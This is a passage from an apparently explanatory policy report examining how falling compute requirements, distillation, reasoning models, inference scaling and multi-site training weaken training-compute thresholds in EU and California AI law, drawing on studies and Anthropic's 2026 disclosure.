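where S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 known scores, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index. By this measure the best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

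The next step was to separate better methods from bigger training runs. For that they used a second formula:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the ability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained four sizes in each generation by the same recipe, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly fall in required compute of

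e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Better methods therefore account for a little over half of the 0.55 units gained each year. The remaining 0.25 is about what the formula gives if compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the pace Kumar and Manning cite.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, mostly because k is hard to estimate. The first two Llama generations imply yearly falls of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. A lower k means that extra compute does less for ability, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it can change the result substantially. Lowering k from 0.168 to the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12 would by itself double the estimate to 12. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude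 it.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models. Tracking the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, gives a central estimate of 9-fold and a range of 3-fold to 40-fold.

Another difficulty for statistical studies is that developers raised compute and improved their methods at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain by a factor of ten. The eight-month halving time in the 2024 study implied a total gain of 22,000-fold, which a tenfold correction would reduce to about 2,000-fold.

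Experiments can avoid this problem, since the researcher controls the compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period. Together these improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for the untested improvements still brought the total to under 100, which leaves the rest of the 22,000 unexplained.

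Mostly, they think, into gains that appear only in large runs. The leading language models before 2017 were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary of it. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, then replaced them. In the experiments a transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a 29th to reach a harder one. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the trend gives these savings:

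- 352-fold from the switch to early transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and amount of data
- 2.6-fold from all the other improvements they counted

The product is about 3,400, or roughly 2.1-fold a year, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The first figure accounts for most of the product but is also the least certain, since it extrapolates a trend from models of at most 29 million parameters to far larger ones. If the pattern is even roughly right, a single yearly rate is misleading, because a company training at 10^25 operations and a university group training at 10^18 have seen different rates of progress.

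The measured growth in efficiency also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever larger modern models first with LSTMs and then with ordinary transformers. Against LSTMs, efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year, but this growth requires no new inventions, because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs get bigger. Against ordinary transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so efficiency does not grow. The right comparison for a regulator is with the methods in use when the threshold was set, and long historical averages may overstate how fast the compute needed falls after that.

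Data explains some of the disagreement too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and published recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were largely independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, much slower than the sixfold estimate. The experiment may well understate progress at large developers, which do not publish their best recipes. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design aims to keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

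Large developers have better figures but seldom publish them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year and guesses how companies calculate them. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3. Some of that gain comes from the larger run, since with only 10^25 operations the new methods might match the old ones at 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. He thinks the overstatement is small for companies that compare their methods every few months.

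The range of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window* covers most of these results. Its lower end matches the eight-month halving time in the 2024 study. Its upper end exceeds the widest range in *A Rosetta Stone* and is best treated as an extreme case. Most central estimates lie between 2 and 10.

### How long a threshold keeps its meaning

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

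years = log 10 ÷ log g

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today. The last column is for a cluster of 1,000 chips, each running at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second.

| Yearly fall (g) | Years for a tenfold fall | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after three years | Years until 1,000 chips can do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
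| 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 0.8 |

Today the cluster would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. It performs about 3.1 × 10^24 in 90 days, so the compute requirement has to fall 32-fold before the cluster can meet it in that time.

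California's first review of its 10^26 compute threshold is due about fifteen months after the law passed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it will have fallen almost tenfold by then. The threshold would have to be about 10^25 to cover the abilities the legislature had in mind.

Cheaper hardware also brings a given ability within a fixed budget sooner. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.35-fold yearly gain in operations per dollar. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that cuts the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) forecast a similar decline, a thousandfold within five years. Performing 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, so under that forecast a developer could get the same ability for about $70,000 by 2029.

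The formula is more reliable for small reductions in compute than for large ones. A drop from 10^26 to 10^25 operations stays within the range of large training runs, where the same methods work well. *The Closing Window* also considers the end point, when a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model and compute rules become unworkable. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the formula reduces 10^26 operations to 90 days' work for one data centre chip in under six years. But if the largest gains in efficiency require large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, developers cannot carry those gains down to one chip.

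The value of g is also unlikely to stay constant. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain in ability at the frontier almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This is only moderate evidence, because their test also detected a change in 38% of simulations that had none. A separate project that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete found a similar speed-up that year.

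### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic said that these changes had already undermined the 10^26 threshold. Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better methods, and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research into those methods.

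That same day Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures for pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, he also wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He and McCandlish helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws that helped make training compute look like a good guide to ability, which gives their doubts about that measure some weight.

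As a result, California's duties for each new frontier model appear not to cover most of the Claude models of 2026. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules.

Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law. By June 2026 it wanted a lower figure. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposed to cover developers that meet two conditions:

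- They develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- They earn over $500 million a year from AI, or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. According to the framework, the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. If that compute falls sixfold each year, the move to 10^25 gains regulators only about 1.3 years, so the annual review matters more than the new number. The financial condition spares small companies the paperwork, but it would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as methods improve.

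McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. He cannot be sure, since the others also keep their compute totals secret. He acknowledged that disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic gave no total for any particular model and did not name the exceptions, so the disclosure does not show how far below the threshold a leading model can be. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes a later clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, so the company did not get under 10^26 by leaving out the later stages of training.

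Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates training compute from public information, replied there that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. He thinks Opus 5.5 is probably above it too, and that several earlier Opus models are below it. If he is right, the 10^26 threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models but not the tier beneath them.

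His revised figures also show how fragile such estimates are. He had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips. He now guesses that they used half as many chips working on 16-bit numbers, which the chips process at half the speed. By the hardware formula, 25,000 H100s at 40% of peak perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, a quarter of his earlier total. Half of that reduction (on a logarithmic scale) comes from changing the guess about number format, not from better training methods.

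The opening post in the discussion warns that if the frontier takes less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. Several proposals for an international slowdown rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. One of them would publish new methods, on the assumption that nobody could use them without a monitored cluster. Nesov answers that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods found since are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26.

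### Does high compute still mark the frontier?

Better methods help rich developers as much as poor ones, and perhaps more. When a method triples in efficiency, a company with a large cluster can use it to train a stronger model instead of a cheaper one. On this view, high training compute still identifies the leading models, even as older abilities spread to everyone else. CNAS expected a few companies to be at the frontier while the abilities behind it spread rapidly.

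The figures in *A Rosetta Stone* support the argument. A developer that never increases its compute gains about 0.3 units of ability a year from better methods, while the frontier gains 0.55. It takes about 1.85 years to match one year of frontier progress, so it falls steadily further behind. A developer with equally good methods but always a tenth of the leader's compute stays about 0.39 units behind. It also gains 0.55 units a year, so it reaches each new ability about 0.7 years after the leader.

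That delay is valuable if governments use it to study a new ability while only a handful of companies have it, and to patch software or stock vaccines before it becomes common. But a threshold that picks out the leading developers will not catch every dangerous model. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon is no less harmful when a hundred developers have it than when one does. On this reply, then, high compute still works as an early warning if the threshold moves with the frontier, but a fixed threshold will miss later models that reach the same ability with less compute.

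People can get an old ability without training a model, because some developers publish their models' parameters as open weights, which anyone can download. *The Closing Window* puts the leading open models at around a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard disk. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. For any ability that an open model has, everyone else has to wait only for the model's release and the download. The gap between open models and the best closed ones then matters more than the gap between small training runs and large ones.

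The gap may also close by itself. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will eventually come close to the leaders because extra compute yields less and less. They use a scaling law with a floor:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × (training compute)^(−0.155)

Their small developer spends $1,000 on each model, enough at the start for 10^20 operations. Every year hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper and methods 2.8 times more efficient. The leader starts with the same budget but also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. From these assumptions one can work out the gap in loss between them:

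- 0.12 after one year
- 0.20 at its peak, after 3.3 years
- 0.09 after ten years

By the tenth year the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much, yet its advantage is less than half its peak. Both developers are approaching the floor, and the leader has less room to improve.

The model assumes that better methods help a $1,000 run as much as a giant one, but the experiments with LSTMs and transformers contradict this. (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson worked on both papers.) Those experiments suggest that better methods made runs of about 10^16 operations only 20 times more efficient over a decade, or 1.35 times a year. If the small developer's methods improve at that rate and nothing else changes, the gap peaks at 0.41 and is still 0.30 after ten years, so small developers would catch up later than the model predicts, if at all.

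A small gap in loss can also mean a large gap in ability. Suppose the leader's model completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and the small developer's model 95%. On a task of 50 steps, such as breaking into a well-defended network, the leader's model succeeds about 60% of the time and the small developer's about 8%. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that the leader's advantage lasts longer when they require several correct answers in a row. They are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that no human text contains. The floor would then no longer limit the model.

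Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best model at any price has narrowed rapidly. When they compared small models with large ones, using parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. The second comparison is the relevant one for a training threshold, because a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to develop. So there is little sign yet that small training runs are catching up.

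### Whether better methods need compute

If researchers needed huge amounts of compute to discover better methods, limits on chips would slow the fall in compute needed for a given ability, and a compute threshold would stay useful for longer. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

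Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. The researchers who invented the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, less than a millionth of a 10^26 run. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, since they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and only needed a short test. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, could have developed about half of the 36. He concludes that limits on compute would not dramatically slow progress in methods, and that US chip export rules are unlikely to do so in rival countries.

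His totals leave out failed experiments and the later work of confirming that an idea succeeds in a large model. Leaving out the confirmation work matters a lot if gains depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small tests but enormous in large ones, so a laboratory with eight chips could have invented the transformer without learning how large its advantage would become. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some methods do worse than existing ones in small runs and better in large ones. Only a developer with a lot of compute would find those methods.

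However, the past may be a poor guide to what researchers would do under a compute limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods have favoured large training runs because developers were building larger runs and had little reason to look for alternatives. Barnett likewise expects scarce compute to push research towards methods that suit small compute budgets. Strict limits could therefore speed up the kind of progress that most weakens a training threshold.

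Research is using more compute. Among innovations that took a measurable amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take around 10^24 operations and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly recommends that companies publish, among other figures, how they divide up their compute.

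A developer can thus depend on an enormous stock of chips while every model it releases stays under the 10^26 threshold. The threshold applies to the final training run, but much of the compute that made that run efficient went into experiments, which are not included under any training threshold.

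## Reasoning models, distillation and other substitutes for training compute

When better methods help every developer about equally, a regulator can lower the training-compute threshold to match. Other techniques are harder to adjust for because they improve one model far more than another trained with the same number of operations. The gain may depend on which stronger model's outputs were used in training, or on how long a buyer lets the model run before answering. If the law counts neither factor, no single number of training operations corresponds to a given level of ability.

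### Training models to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it break a problem into parts and correct mistakes. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The added training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and the same amount of extra pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

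Part of o1's gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught the model to make good use of long reasoning. The rest came from the extra inference compute it used on every answer. The EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning but not this inference compute.

Training compute thresholds also give the same weight to every operation they count. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Suppose one developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pretraining and a fifth as many on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.6 × 10^24. Another spends 1.1 × 10^25 on pretraining alone. Only the second developer crosses the EU threshold, though its model is probably much worse at mathematics. OpenAI's models show a similar reversal. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less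 training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor because OpenAI had shifted its effort to the later stages of training.

Further gains from reinforcement learning may take more compute than the first ones did. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI spent about 10^26 operations on the later stages of Grok 4 without much visible improvement. He has also estimated, from charts OpenAI published with o1, that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that a newer training algorithm more than doubled the rate of improvement in smaller experiments.

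If Ord is right, reasoning training mostly gives a one-time jump in capability, which the leading developers have already made. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the jump is equivalent to using ten times more training compute on some benchmarks. A regulator could lower the threshold tenfold to allow for it. The new threshold would be right on average, but too strict for models without this training and too lenient for those with unusually good training.

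### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens, or from text the teacher has generated. An early student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. Meta trained its small and medium Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one.

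The training compute saved by distillation varies widely. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) reproduce data in which the best distilled models need 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving. They also cite a student model that took 50 times less compute than its teacher. For policy purposes, they assume a saving of up to tenfold.

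Someone still has to train the teacher model, but the law mostly excludes that compute from the student's total. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines and California's SB 53 treat the main sources of ability as follows.

| Computation | Does the EU count it? | Does California count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher | No | No mention |
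| Writing private synthetic data | Yes, including rejected text | No mention |
| Training reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning | No | No mention |
| Earlier training of a model that the developer builds on | Yes | Yes |
| Answering users after release | No | No |

Leaving out reward models matters because OpenAI's researchers partly credited them for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

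When a model is trained by distillation, its own training compute no longer indicates its ability. A student model trained with 10^24 operations may get most of its ability from a teacher trained with 10^26. But a developer must train a capable teacher before anyone can distill it, so a compute threshold can still identify the first model with a new ability, even if it misses the students distilled from it.

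Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the law either cover every student model whose teacher was above the compute threshold or apply a threshold ten times lower to all student models. The first option seems better because it bases coverage on the model that the student's abilities came from and does not require estimating how much compute distillation saves. New York dropped a rule of this kind from the final RAISE Act. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against a developer that collects answers from a rival's public service, since an authority would have to prove where the training text came from and the developer may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

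A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it secret and sell only the student. In California, a large developer would still have to send the state summaries of the risks from a teacher it used internally, but the duties for new frontier models would not apply to the student.

### Building on an existing model

Developers can also save compute by starting from a model they already have. In kickstarting, trained game-playing programs help train a new one, which can end up outperforming them. One program trained this way needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch. A related technique, reincarnation, reuses the results of earlier reinforcement learning. It cuts compute 10- to 15-fold when the new program only has to match the old one, but 2- to 5-fold when it has to surpass it.

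Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 20% to 76% of the usual compute. They would lower a 10^26 threshold to 5 × 10^25 for such models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be safe. A special rule hardly seems worthwhile, because two honest estimates of the compute used in one training run can differ by a factor of two, and both the EU and California already count the compute from the earlier training.

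Their proposal for fine-tuning is to count it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They wanted to separate disguised retraining from the small adjustments that people make all the time. Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. The 15% comes from a scaling law in which loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15. They take a 2% fall in loss as the smallest improvement that one can reliably tell from chance, and the compute needed for it is

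0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more than before, which they round up.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to pretraining. The reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 10% of the original compute, so a 15% rule would not have covered it. The paper itself mentions a method that greatly improves some results with 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute. California's law counts all fine-tuning, so adopting the proposal would weaken it.

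Sparse designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, are easier to deal with. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion at a time. The unused parameters add nothing to the training compute counted under the law, although they still hold knowledge that the model can use. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that effective training compute rises about threefold for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, and sixfold for one that uses a thirtieth. Any developer can adopt such a design, so a lower threshold can offset the gain.

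### Buying ability after release

Ord makes two arguments against relying on training compute. One is that a buyer can raise a model's performance above the level its training suggests by using more compute on each answer. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. Nobody would pay for that on every task, but someone who wants help with a chemical weapon needs only a few good answers and can afford to spend heavily on each.

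Ord acknowledges that performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. He also accepts that the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute, because they benefit from longer reasoning too. He would adjust the thresholds rather than abandon them.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures for the largest possible trades:

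- Tree search, in which a program explores many continuations before it picks one, can replace 40-fold training compute with 40-fold inference.
- Generating many answers and keeping the best can replace tenfold training compute with 28-fold inference, if the answers are expensive to check.
- If the answers are cheap to check, the same method can replace a thousandfold training compute with a millionfold inference.

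Their rule of thumb was that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of training compute for somewhat more than one of inference.

Ruiloba Portilla tested this on reasoning models. He was working on a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. He wanted to know whether inference could make such a ban useless. He took benchmark results and token counts from the testing company Artificial Analysis and training compute from Epoch AI's database. The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mathematics competition, a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by token count and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

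On all four benchmarks, and for models from every half-year examined, the gains shrank as models used more tokens, and scores eventually stopped rising. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before they stopped improving. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla then compared the number of tokens that models with different training compute needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Those trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much. But his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures agree with the older rule of thumb.

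Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, as he acknowledges. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so each of its tokens takes fewer operations. If size grows with the square root of training compute, as is usual when developers balance size and data, each token takes about a third as many. The 14-fold increase in tokens would then be less than a fivefold increase in operations, and replacing training compute would take less inference compute than he suggests. His comparison could also understate the inference needed, because the models with less training compute that reached 70% may be newer and use better methods, and some of that progress would then be credited to inference. He had too little data to separate the effects of better methods and more inference, and most of the compute figures for closed models are outside estimates.

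OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the larger model took nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model did better at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more on harder benchmarks. These results rest on very few data points and only one pair of models, but they suggest that longer reasoning is least able to make up for less training compute on hard tasks.

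Ord's example requires inference to substitute for three orders of magnitude of training compute. If replacing each order takes 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, replacing all three would take 4,000 to 16,000 times more, close to his figure of 10,000. Because the curves flatten, one model is unlikely to get that far by reasoning for longer. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also finds that the substitution works only within a limited range.

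However, Ruiloba Portilla measured only single attempts. This leaves out generating many answers and checking them, the method with the largest span in the 2023 estimates. The method is well suited to breaking into software, because an attacker can run each attempt against a copy of the program and see if it works. A million 1,000-token attempts by a model with 70 billion parameters take about 1.4 × 10^20 operations in total. One chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second can perform these in four days at 40% of its peak speed. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, inference can make training compute an unreliable guide to ability. For most other tasks, inference moves the threshold by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude.

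Companies with many customers have a reason to do the opposite and use more training compute to reduce inference compute. If a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, increasing training compute tenfold can cut inference compute tenfold for the same performance, which reduces the total from 101 units to 20. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to use similar amounts of compute for both. This keeps training compute fairly informative about popular commercial products, but less so about a model that someone uses for one attack.

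Buyers can also make a model more capable by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, as an example of how much tools can help. No training compute threshold accounts for tools, and it is hard to see how one could.

### Turning long reasoning into training data

Ord also argues that developers can use long reasoning to train the next model. A model that reasons at length produces better answers than it could give quickly, and the developer trains a new model to give those answers without the long reasoning. The new model then reasons at length, and the cycle repeats.

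AlphaGo Zero learned Go in this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of positions before each move, and then trained to predict the results of that search. After 40 days its rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without any search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, because it had learned to predict much of what the search would find.

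In Go the rules determine who has won, so the program always had a reliable signal to learn from. Mathematics and programming offer a similar signal, but many other subjects do not. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet visibly succeeded with the full cycle in language models, though OpenAI had reportedly used o1's output to train o3. He thought the cycle might stall early or need ever larger models. Ruiloba Portilla found conditions that favour the cycle. Models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that makes best use of a given amount of training compute, so generating text with them takes less compute. He could not tell from public data whether any developer was running the cycle.

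The EU counts the operations used to produce private training text, so a single long programme of this kind could cross its threshold. But a developer that trains a new student in each round may leave out the training of every earlier teacher. Ten rounds of 9 × 10^24 operations would total 9 × 10^25 without any one model crossing 10^25. If each round improved the model, the last would be far more capable than expected from its declared total. Declared compute would then no longer track capability even at the frontier, where ordinary distillation leaves that link intact.

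### Limits on inference compute

One response is to count inference as well. The AI Act refers to the computation used for a model's training, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that regulators would have to interpret this wording quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable. Ord mentions a two-level threshold of 10^26 operations of pretraining for ordinary models and perhaps 10^24 for models trained to use heavy inference. He worries that this would make the threshold less clear. The lower level would also now cover most large models, since nearly all leading developers train for reasoning.

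Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10^15 operations on a request instead of 10^11. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, though it is four. They treat it as equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model would count as trained with 10^26 operations.

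The baseline of 10^11 operations is a more serious problem. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, so the baseline covers roughly one token rather than a whole request. An ordinary 1,000-token answer would already be three orders of magnitude above it, and under this rule almost any model trained with 10^24 operations could count as a 10^26 one. A better baseline would fix that, but the developer would still not know how much inference its buyers will use, especially if it has published the model's parameters.

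Someone would also have to monitor inference. *Beyond Training* reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and those that depend on a commercial provider become ineffective when people run models on their own computers.

A threshold on inference would go out of date just as a threshold on training does. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In April 2025 o4-mini used about 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. A limit of 20 million tokens would have applied to o4-mini but not to GPT-5.2. Distillation is one reason for the change, since a student model can learn to reach a conclusion without all of its teacher model's steps.

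The cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen accordingly, though the rate is uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied each model's price per token by the tokens it used on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a suite of benchmarks, then tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several scores. The median fall in cost was 73-fold a year. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates raised the figure to 32,000-fold, mostly because o1 had been so expensive at one score level. Without that level, the weighted figure was 27-fold. Epoch AI's rough estimate is only 5- to 10-fold a year, and it warns that benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of distilled models. These estimates measure falls in price, which reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as fewer operations.

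Ordinary use is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A fixed limit on a customer's total inference would therefore restrict more and more harmless businesses while the compute needed for a dangerous answer kept falling.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of models that already fall under the stricter rules must take inference compute into account when they assess risks. This avoids the need for a second threshold, but it does not cover a model trained with 10^24 operations, which nobody is required to test.

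## Training spread over many sites

Spreading a training run over many sites changes who can see the operations that the law counts, whereas distillation and long reasoning change how much ability a developer gets from each one. The total number of operations usually rises because the method wastes some work, but each site performs only a small part of them.

Governments can set computing thresholds for models or for clusters. A model threshold, such as the EU's 10^25, applies to the total operations used to train a model, wherever the training took place. A cluster threshold applies to the speed of the machines in one place. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10^20 operations per second as a typical figure, and President Biden's 2023 order used the same one. A developer that splits a training run among enough small sites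 can exceed the model threshold while keeping every site below the cluster threshold.

### Why distance slows training

To train a large model quickly, a developer gives groups of chips identical copies of it and different parts of the training text. At each step, every group calculates a gradient, a small proposed adjustment to each parameter. The groups average their gradients and apply the result, so the copies stay identical. Developers normally train a large model in one data centre because the groups exchange gradients at every step, as Reddy explains in *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026).

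For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16 bits per parameter, one exchange means sending

100 × 10^9 × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10^12 bits = 200 gigabytes

Over a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), each exchange between sites takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If a training step takes ten seconds of computing and the sites exchange data after every step, their chips are idle more than 99% of the time. If they exchange data once every 500 steps, the chips compute for 83 minutes and wait for 27, so they are idle about a quarter of the time.

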